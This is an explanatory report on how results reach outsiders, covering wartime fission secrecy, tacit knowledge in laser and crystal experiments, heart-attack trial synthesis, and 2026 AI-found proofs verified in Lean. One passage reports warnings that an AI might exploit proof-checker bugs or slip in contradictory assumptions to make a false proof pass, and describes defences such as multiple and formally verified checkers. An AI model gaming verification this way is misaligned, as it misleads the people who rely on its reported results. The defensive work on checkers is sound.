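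Szilard and Fermi also disagreed about what to do. According to Szilard, both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean preparing for one. In July 1939 Szilard's calculations made a reactor of uranium and graphite look very promising. Graphite, a form of carbon, slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium-235. Fermi responded coolly to the idea. Szilard said that nobody in the United States did any experiments towards a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

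Szilard was right about graphite. But he had also hoped to use beryllium and then indium, so an outsider judging only by the two men's records would have had good reason to trust Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize.

Most of the leading physicists were doubtful about a bomb. Bohr, Fermi and Joliot's group all thought it would take many years, if it was possible at all. Weart considers them entirely correct about the bomb they had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, was just as dismissive in a review article.

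In early 1940 Frisch began to doubt what he had written. He and Rudolf Peierls, a fellow refugee in Birmingham, considered a bomb of pure uranium-235, the isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. They estimated that a pound or two might be enough. This was much too low, but the amount actually needed was still small enough for an aircraft to carry. Their memorandum led the British government to set up the Maud Committee, which concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

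Even while all the results were being published, they spread unevenly. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction was possible until Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner visited him in July 1939, about three months after Joliot's group published its neutron count. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt then led to a government committee on uranium. At its meeting that October, an Army officer told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, but he still let them have $2,000 for graphite.

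### How the field closed

Szilard had been proposing an agreement to restrict publication since 1935. In March 1939 both Columbia groups asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers on neutrons, and several leading physicists in Britain and the United States supported the plan. Joliot's group had already published its discovery of the neutrons, and in early April it refused to hold back anything more, partly because a mistaken news release led the French to conclude that an American team had already announced the same result. The French group's neutron count appeared on 22 April and prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Official research programmes followed in both countries.

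After war broke out in September, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States mostly carried on. Szilard withheld a long paper on reactor design in February 1940. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made a reactor practical. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but he agreed when the head of his department asked. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium-238 into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay the paper.

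On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process that Turner predicted. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication. Within a few weeks, and without any government involvement, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what to print.

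An outside physicist's knowledge of fission therefore more or less stopped growing in the second half of June 1940. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) says that fission papers disappeared completely at the end of that year. The later date is plausible, since Breit's committee let some harmless papers through. The table, based mainly on a list by Weart, shows what an outside physicist would have known and missed.

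| Result | When physicists reached it | In print before August 1945? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons split uranium | December 1938 | Yes |
| Each fission releases two or more neutrons | Spring 1939 | Yes |
| Uranium-235 is the isotope that splits most readily | 1939 | Yes |
| Graphite is suitable for a reactor | Spring 1940 | No |
| A reactor can make plutonium, which also splits | Spring 1940 | No |
| A small mass of uranium-235 is enough for a bomb | Spring 1940 | No |
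| A reactor works | 2 December 1942 | No |

Fermi's team started the first reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago, nine years after the "moonshine" speech (Wattenberg 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*). The outsider's information was two and a half years old by then, and more than five years old when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The public learned about the reactor itself after a diffusion lag of 32 months.

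Secrecy also left some very capable outsiders with a mistaken result. German physicists measured graphite themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Publishing Fermi's measurement would probably have corrected the error. Instead, they turned to heavy water, which contains a rare isotope of hydrogen, and never got enough of it.

### Flerov's inference from missing papers

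Breit's committee could keep results out of the journals, but readers could still notice that they were missing. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he became an air force lieutenant and followed uranium research in his spare time. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject, once regular in foreign journals, had disappeared. He concluded that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb.

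Flerov wrote to several scientists and officials, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. He was right about Britain and the United States, but his letter to Stalin came 22 months after the American papers began to disappear, and it may never have reached Stalin's office.

Flerov's letter to Stalin probably mattered less than its fame suggests. On 28 September 1942 the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume, and Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science, later called Flerov's letters one of the essential reasons. But it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw his, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the Maud Committee's report, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* also credits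 secret reports with overturning the Soviet assumption that a bomb was far off.

Lavrenty Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, feared that the British had planted the stolen information about the bomb. Stalin made the bomb a top industrial priority only after Hiroshima, when he set up a special committee on 20 August 1945, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

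How much an outsider can infer from missing papers depends on how likely they were to disappear without a secret project. Suppose a project would certainly stop publication, but that in wartime publication had a one in four chance of stopping anyway because physicists had moved to other work. The silence would then multiply the odds of a project by four. An outsider who had thought a project 50% likely would now think it 80% likely, but one who had started at 10% would reach only 31%.

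Flerov could justify a high starting figure because he understood the physics. In the spring of 1942 he sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, a design for a bomb that brought two pieces of uranium-235 together very quickly. Other Soviet physicists had got part of the way without using the journals' silence as a clue. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued, mainly from published foreign papers, that uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction and should interest the military.

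Silence could have other causes, though. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists had moved to other war work. A foreign reader who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals at the end of that year could have inferred a Soviet bomb project when there was none. Some accounts also treat the lack of an American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's 1940 discovery as a clue, but JF Ptak Science Books points out that Stalin's pact with Hitler was reason enough not to answer. The method also depends on a field normally publishing its results, so it is less useful for results that AI companies keep to themselves.

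Physicists at the frontier misread one another's silence too. In early 1939 Szilard learned of a telegram that called Joliot's experiments secret, and he inferred that Joliot was working on fission. He was right by the time he acted, but Weart found that Joliot had not begun his fission experiments when the telegram's recipient left Paris, so the telegram probably referred to something else. Szilard had written that he might send a cable about secrecy, and when none came for some weeks, Joliot's group wrongly assumed that he had dropped the idea.

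Missing papers are an even poorer guide to how far a project has progressed. When Breit's censorship began, the American chain-reaction experiments were running on a $6,000 government grant, so an outsider who inferred a huge bomb project from the silence would have been wrong. Flerov thought the Germans were working on a bomb as well, according to the Linda Hall Library. They did have a project, but the Soviet mission that he joined in Germany in 1945 to investigate it found that it had not advanced very far.

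## A laser and a heart-attack treatment: published knowledge that spread slowly

If Enrico Fermi had published his measurement of graphite in 1940, German physicists could probably have corrected their own. But publication doesn't always spread knowledge so effectively. In the early 1970s, British physicists read about a new Canadian laser but could not build one from the articles, because they lacked skills that nobody had written down. During the same years, medical journals published trial after trial of a drug that dissolves blood clots. For years nobody combined the results, and most experts did not recommend such drugs for heart attacks until about 1986.

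### Copying the TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. At higher pressures, the electric current that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. Its first model ran in early 1968, although others had assured the builders that the principle could not work.

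The design of the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser stayed secret for two years. A journal then rejected the team's first article as not particularly interesting. Most British physicists heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* on 22 January 1970, and the first full article came out in June.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how other laboratories learned to build the laser. In the summer of 1971, he found seven British laboratories that had built it or were trying to, by asking each one for the names of others (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). To look for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks turned up three, four and one laboratories respectively, all already on his list. He interviewed people at all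 seven and later at five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Every laboratory that successfully copied the laser had learned from one that already had a working model, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. People twice tried to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and they failed both times.

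Laboratories deliberately withheld some of the missing information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask learned little. The British universities also avoided one another, and they arranged no new contacts after Collins told them who else was working on the laser.

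Other details were missing because the builders did not know they mattered. Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example. A physicist who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the wire from there to the electrode would be too long for the laser to work.

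The builders could also take a detail too seriously. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow these instructions found the job impossible. But another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

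A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser, so independent invention was possible, and Collins did not say that nobody could ever build the laser from print. He chose a field that suited his argument, and rivalry between the laboratories makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from secrecy. The delay was also fairly short. Within eighteen months of the first news, seven British laboratories had built the laser or were working on it, and companies soon began to sell it, so buyers did not have to learn how to make one.

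### Tacit knowledge and the sapphire measurements

The laser builders were short of *tacit knowledge*. The term comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi and means know-how that its holders do not or cannot write down, and that passes mainly through personal contact. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, divides it into five kinds. The last example below is one he takes from everyday life, and the others come from his two studies.

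| Kind | Why it isn't in the article | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author hides it or has no room for it | Laser builders who did not volunteer details |
| Mismatched salience | Writer and reader pay attention to different things | The position of the capacitor |
| Ostensive | People can show it but not describe it | How much grease to put on a thread |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | A property of one laboratory's transformer |
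| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how | Speaking one's native language correctly |

His second study concerned a measurement. The quality factor, or *Q*, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the time it takes for the vibrations to shrink to half their size is

0.22 × *Q* ÷ *f* seconds.

For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of *Q* as high as 400 million for sapphire. At that value, a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second would take about 37 minutes to lose half its movement. Nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, at which the crystal would take less than five minutes. Physicists cared about the difference because a high *Q* would make sapphire a good material for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors.

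Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures, but there was a good argument for believing them. A badly mounted crystal loses energy to its support and gives a reading that is too low, while few mistakes could make the reading too high. Other laboratories' failures to reproduce the figures were also weak evidence against them. If a competent laboratory without help from Moscow would fail nine times out of ten when the figures were right, and every time when they were wrong, three independent failures would multiply the odds that the figures were right by 0.9³, or about 0.73. Someone who began 50% confident in the figures should still have been 42% confident.

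In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high *Q* in either place. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks on a piece of sapphire Checkhov had left behind, tried twenty ways of hanging it, and got no higher than about 20 million. When they wrote to Checkhov, he checked his records and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had watched him work. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week, including some 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured more than 100 million. This was well short of the Russian record but at least double any earlier Western result.

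The Glasgow group had learned to hang the crystal from a very short thread of fine silk instead of steel piano wire, and to grease the thread with lard or by running it behind an ear. They had also learned to be more patient, since they used to accept a figure after a morning of similar readings, while Checkhov kept making tiny adjustments for days.

Some of this was already in a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, available in English since 1985. The book mentioned that a film of pork fat between the thread and the crystal was important, and a diagram showed a very short thread. But the book could not convey how much fat to use, and readers could easily take the diagram for a rough sketch.

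Collins attributes only part of the twenty-year delay to tacit knowledge. The Cold War had also kept the two sides apart, and Western physicists suspected that the Russians had special crystals. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had matched the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire, so personal contact was not strictly necessary. As a simple remedy for such delays, Collins suggests that authors state how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now. A reader who knew that success had taken 165 attempts, to use his invented example, would not give up after twenty.

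### Adding up the heart-attack trials

Doctors could learn to give streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug run into a vein, without spending a week in someone else's hospital. Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart muscle, so the treatment made sense in principle. Researchers ran 33 randomised trials of it between 1959 and 1988. Fewer patients died with the drug in 25 of them, but only six reached statistical significance on their own, according to Mulrow (1994), in *Rationale for systematic reviews*. Someone reading the trials one at a time could easily conclude that the question was still open.

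A *meta-analysis* combines the results of similar trials into one estimate. A *cumulative* meta-analysis repeats the calculation each time a new trial appears, which shows when the combined evidence became convincing. One common method has four steps.

1. Put all the trials in order of date.
2. For each trial, work out the *odds ratio*, which is the number of deaths per survivor with the drug divided by the same number without it. A value below 1 favours the drug.
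3. Take a weighted average of the logarithms of these ratios, giving more weight to trials with less random error, which are usually the larger ones.
4. Repeat the average after each trial, and note when its 95% confidence interval first lies entirely below 1.

Suppose that in a trial of 300 patients, 30 of the 150 who don't get the drug die, compared with 24 of the 150 who do get it. The odds ratio is 0.76, but its confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 1.38, so chance could explain the difference. If eight trials all give this result, the combined ratio is still 0.76, but the interval narrows to between 0.62 and 0.94.

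The real figures were very similar. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) found that by 1973 eight trials with 2,432 patients gave an odds ratio of 0.74, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.92. Another 25 trials with 34,542 patients narrowed the interval but barely changed the estimate. Anyone can repeat the calculation with the trial data and code in Viechtbauer's *dat.lau1992*.

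*A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations* (Antman, Lau and colleagues, 1992), by the same team, compared the evidence with what experts recommended to doctors. The team collected review articles on heart-attack treatment and every edition of the general medical textbooks in English. Two members read each text and recorded which treatments it recommended. It took 13 years from when the trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked for more than half the experts to recommend them, even for particular groups of patients. Counting from 1973, that was 1986. The 13-year figure comes from the full paper, as quoted in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*.

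### How late the experts really were

Only part of the 13 years is diffusion lag. The evidence was in the journals in 1973, but nobody had combined it, so even the best-informed cardiologists did not know the overall result. The paper's figures for aspirin and similar drugs make the lag easier to measure. Most reviewers recommended them for routine use from 1986, ten years after the trials could have settled the matter but only six years after the first published meta-analysis.

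For clot-dissolving drugs, the length of the delay depends heavily on where the count starts. The table takes 1986 as the end.

| Starting point | Year | Years until most experts recommended the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Combined streptokinase trials pass the usual test of significance (*P* < 0.05) | 1971 | 15 |
| They pass a stricter test (*P* < 0.01) | 1973 | 13 |
| They pass a much stricter test (*P* < 0.001) | 1977 | 9 |
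| A published analysis combines eight trials and finds 20% fewer deaths | 1982 | 4 |
| The evidence passes a test that allows for repeated checking | 1985 | 1 |

The first three dates come from Mulrow, and the last two from *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (Boesen and Gluud, 2024). Boesen and Gluud think the usual story is unfair to the experts. One of their objections is that a cumulative meta-analysis tests the data again after every trial, which makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, but ten tests on steadily growing data give at least one about 19% of the time. The early tests should therefore require stronger evidence. With that correction, the evidence for streptokinase became conclusive only with a trial that ended in 1985.

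They also doubt that anyone should have combined the early trials. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo and others with heparin, another anti-clotting drug. Some counted deaths after three weeks and others after six months, and several had uncertain randomisation or let doctors know who was getting the drug. The first large trial with neither of those last two problems was the one that ended in 1985. Two very large trials followed, GISSI with 11,712 patients (1986) and ISIS-2 with 17,187 (1988), and both found that streptokinase saved lives. On this view, an expert who waited until 1986 was being careful. Boesen and Gluud used a test developed at the institute where they work and did not register their plan in advance, but the trial reports clearly show the differences between the early trials.

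The 1982 starting point fits the idea of a diffusion lag best, because some researchers had published the combined result by then. By 1985 the ISIS-2 investigators were sure enough to write that "any plausible biases" could not explain the effect, though they still went ahead with their trial. Other experts were much slower. According to the James Lind Library, the 1987 edition of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still said that the benefits were not established. A lag of four or five years is long for a treatment that prevents about a fifth of deaths, but it is much shorter than 13 years.

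### Experts who recommended too much

Experts also recommended treatments that had not been shown to save lives. Lidocaine steadies the heart's rhythm, and doctors gave it to heart-attack patients to prevent ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. By 1990 there were 15 randomised trials, and together they showed no reduction in deaths. Mulrow reports that most reviews kept recommending it.

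The experts mistakenly treated a plausible mechanism as proof that lidocaine was beneficial, but the trials did not prove that it was harmful either. *Effects of prophylactic lidocaine in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (1988) combined 14 trials with 9,155 patients, but the trials followed most patients for only a few hours and recorded only 137 deaths. A later review, *Prophylactic lidocaine for myocardial infarction*, searched for trials up to April 2015 and still found considerable uncertainty about the effect on deaths.

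Combining the results of small trials can also mislead. In 1994 Mulrow named intravenous magnesium as an effective treatment that experts were neglecting. The next year a trial with about 58,000 patients found that it did not reduce deaths, so experts who had been slow to recommend it turned out to be right. Egger and Davey Smith drew lessons from the reversal in *Misleading meta-analysis* (1995).

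Disappointments like this are common enough that some delay is sensible. Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014), in *Accumulating Research*, reviewed 50 reports containing more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses. They found many treatments whose effect was clear well before researchers stopped running trials, but also many whose early promise faded. Reversals from poor early results to good ones were fewer and weaker, perhaps because researchers give up on treatments that start badly. The review also cites an analysis of 85,000 meta-analyses in which early trials tended to exaggerate the benefits. An outsider who combines published results can sometimes recognize an effect before the experts do, but should expect the first estimates to shrink.

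### Where the figure of 17 years comes from

Writers on medicine often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. The usual source is *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), which makes the narrower claim that it takes 17 years to turn 14% of original research to the benefit of patients. Balas and Boren calculated the 17 years by adding five intervals.

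| Interval | Years |
|---|---|
| Submission of a paper to acceptance | 0.5 |
| Acceptance to publication | 0.6 |
| Publication to listing in databases | 0.3 |
| Databases to reviews and textbooks | 6.0 |
| Reviews and textbooks to use | 9.3 |
| Total | 16.7 |

The six years came from Antman's study, as the low end of a range from 6 to 13. Using 13 instead would not change the total, because Balas and Boren calculated the last interval by subtraction. For nine medical procedures, they estimated that the share of patients who received a procedure rose by about 3.2 percentage points a year after a landmark trial. At that pace, use would reach 50% after 50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years. They subtracted the 6.3 years they had already counted between publication and textbooks, which left 9.3 for the last interval. The 17 years are therefore 15.6 years from publication to 50% use, plus about one year to get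 a paper published.

The famous figure depends on nine procedures, an assumption that use grows in a straight line, and the choice of 50% use as the endpoint. The same method gives 9 years with an endpoint of 25% and 26 years with 80%. Use of the nine procedures also varied widely, from under 20% for one cancer test to about 70% for mammography. The 14% is just as fragile, because it is the product of four estimates of how much research survives each stage (82% × 54% × 50% × 65%), which came from separate studies of different kinds of research.

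Other researchers have also arrived at 17 years, which makes the number look more solid than it is. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers that had measured delays in medical research. Three gave an average of 17 years, but for different parts of the process. Few of the 23 were comparable, because they measured the time between different events. Morris and her colleagues concluded that researchers needed to agree on definitions before anyone could use such averages to shorten the delays.

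### Believing a result and using it

Balas and Boren's figure describes when patients receive a treatment, while Antman's study recorded what experts recommended in print. Neither directly measures what doctors believed. A cardiologist convinced by the 1982 analysis might not have had a textbook chapter to revise until 1987. Another who was convinced might still not have used the drug because regulators had not approved it, the hospital had not bought it, or patients arrived too late for it to help. Mulrow notes that streptokinase could have been shown to save lives long before the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for this purpose.

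The physicists also believed results before they could reproduce them. British laser builders believed a 1970 news item reporting that the Canadians had succeeded, and then struggled to do the same. The Glasgow group believed the Moscow group's figures within days of arriving in Moscow in 1998, but could not measure a high *Q* themselves until a year later. Without that belief, they would probably have given up. A physicist who had often built another kind of laser, the helium–neon, told Collins that starting one took so much patience that "you would never believe it" could work unless you already knew that it did.

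People can also keep using a treatment after the good reasons to believe in it are gone, as happened with lidocaine. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of what people think a technology can do, and the slow adoption of AI in hospitals is weak evidence that doctors doubt its abilities. One reliable report can be enough to learn that something is possible, even when copying it takes years.

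## AI mathematics in 2025 and 2026: results from models not yet released

A written mathematical proof contains what a reader needs to check it, so a company can publish a proof and keep the model that found it private. By contrast, a physicist who heard in 1970 that a new laser worked had to trust the report until somebody else built one. In 2026 AI companies published proofs that convinced outsiders of new theorems, often within days, although many of the proofs came from models that only the companies could use.

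### Five results and their dates

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model it had not yet released had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had to mark the solutions. The contest problems already had known answers, whereas the results in the table were new.

| Result | Announced | Model | How outsiders could check it |
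|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | 20 May 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | By reading the proof |
| Better bound on the zeros of the zeta function | 10 August 2026 | Unreleased research version of Claude | By reading the paper |
| Navier–Stokes problem solved | 8 September 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | By computer |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | 20 November 2026 | Claude, working with an Anthropic mathematician | By computer |
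| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture proved | 2 December 2026 | Internal version of Gemini 4 | By computer, for the main theorems |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Quanta Magazine (2026) described OpenAI's counterexample as the first historically significant proof from an AI model, though human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given several mathematicians early access and published their reactions. On the first day, most readers therefore relied on experts the company had picked.

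The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals zero. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The hypothesis states that every zero apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of exactly 1/2. In the summer of 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude failed, but in the attempt raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. That was a reasonable reading of the August result, and it remained up to date for about three months.

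OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down even when the forces on the fluid are smooth. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline in his note. The timeline ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement that covers a family of similar functions. The finished result therefore stayed private for about four days.

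Google DeepMind's December result is about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. A team of AI agents found the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's report that month.

### How a stranger can check 17 million lines

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check them. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written. No referee could read it all, but none had to, because a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

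Lean users also share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, so nobody has to formalise the basics again. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians like being able to work with "people that they never met before".

Accepting a Lean proof still depends on the answers to four questions. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered all four on 21 November, about a day after the release.

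1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? The definition was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile without errors? Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all obtained the same raw proof file.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
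4. Is every step valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

The first question takes the most human judgment but involves very little text. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A number theorist can compare that sentence with a textbook in a minute, though the underlying definition of the zeta function also needs careful checking.

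On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) wrote in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would need to check which theorem the code really proved. The post was last edited at 15:05 UTC. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the code finished compiling at 16:43 and that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the exported proof at 19:05. At 21:19, about six hours after the last edit to Yates's post, another program confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement, which answered his question.

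Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model had helped find the proof. That connection is a reason not to rely on his log alone, but he also posted the files and instructions, so anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the work. The fastest checker took just over three minutes on a large machine.

Checkers can contain bugs. In December 2025, Rute (2025) warned other Lean users that an AI might exploit one to make a false proof look sound, or might insert contradictory assumptions before the theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that developers saw a brief surge of them. Breitner had not seen an AI exploit one without being asked to, but he still wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a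 false theorem as long as standard set theory is sound.

Using several checkers helps as long as they don't share flaws. If a false proof had a 1% chance of getting past each of three checkers, and their bugs were unrelated, it would get past all three one time in a million. A mistake common to all three would remove most of that protection, which is why Breitner thought the field needed a checker that had itself been proved correct.

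A rival proof shows how much slower the traditional method is. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI, with other mathematicians. Williams reported on 24 November that they were still working through it. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Masullo himself considers the draft far from ready, but experts can take months to check even a finished manuscript if it is long.

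Formal checking can also delay an announcement. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working with Alpöge on fluid equations, released three results with Lean proofs in September but held back a fourth because its check had not finished. OpenAI announced its own Navier–Stokes proof, fully formalised in Lean, hours after Buckmaster's post.

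### Believing a proof without understanding it

Specialists accepted the Riemann proof before they understood it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. Experts had made more progress in understanding an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they had unpacked its argument by 19 October, which set it apart from other recent AI proofs.

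A Lean check also doesn't show how a proof was found. Alpöge wrote that he had guided Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him, and Quanta Magazine judged that the result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have needed a human expert. Rumours about the origin of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof were circulating among mathematicians even before the company announced it. OpenAI denied them, but the Lean files could not settle the dispute.

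A few famous successes do not show how often a model fails. Companies have more reason to publicise solved problems than unsolved ones, so Anthropic's account of the unsuccessful attempt in August is unusual. Outsiders can learn more from problems that the companies did not choose, such as those in First Proof, a test that mathematicians run to establish the technology's strengths and weaknesses. The Washington Post covered its second round.

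Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other fields. Williams raised the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. One likely reason is that mathematical work can be checked automatically. Automatic checking has also helped AI advance on METR's software tasks. Progress is likely to be slower in fields where work can't be checked this way, and outsiders will find it harder to confirm.

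### How mathematicians changed their minds

In September 2025 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how GPT-5 had helped him with a proof. He wrote that AI could get a researcher unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison 2025). In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson acknowledged that by August 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. His first statement was a sound report of what he had been able to use, but anyone who still relied on it eleven months later had an outdated estimate of what AI could do.

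Many other mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone began to experiment with them, Quanta Magazine reported in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026). Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, told the magazine that in 2025 AI had become really useful for many tasks. But according to the article, no single result was yet a world-beating breakthrough.

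That description was out of date five weeks later, when OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, called the result a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. Earlier ones had interested him mainly as signs of what was coming.

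Some specialists found the news convincing when it concerned their own subject. On 1 August OpenAI announced its ten results, one of which concerned repeated games between players who share quantum information. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on that problem as a graduate student. The next day, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that the batch "hits home in a way the previous announcements did not". He had not heard of one of the earlier problems until an AI solved it, so he could not easily judge how hard it was.

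On 6 October OpenAI released 706 results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

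By then, leading mathematicians were no longer arguing about whether AI could do such things. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, so an outsider would have been wrong to read the declaration as doubt about AI's abilities. They objected that companies were treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

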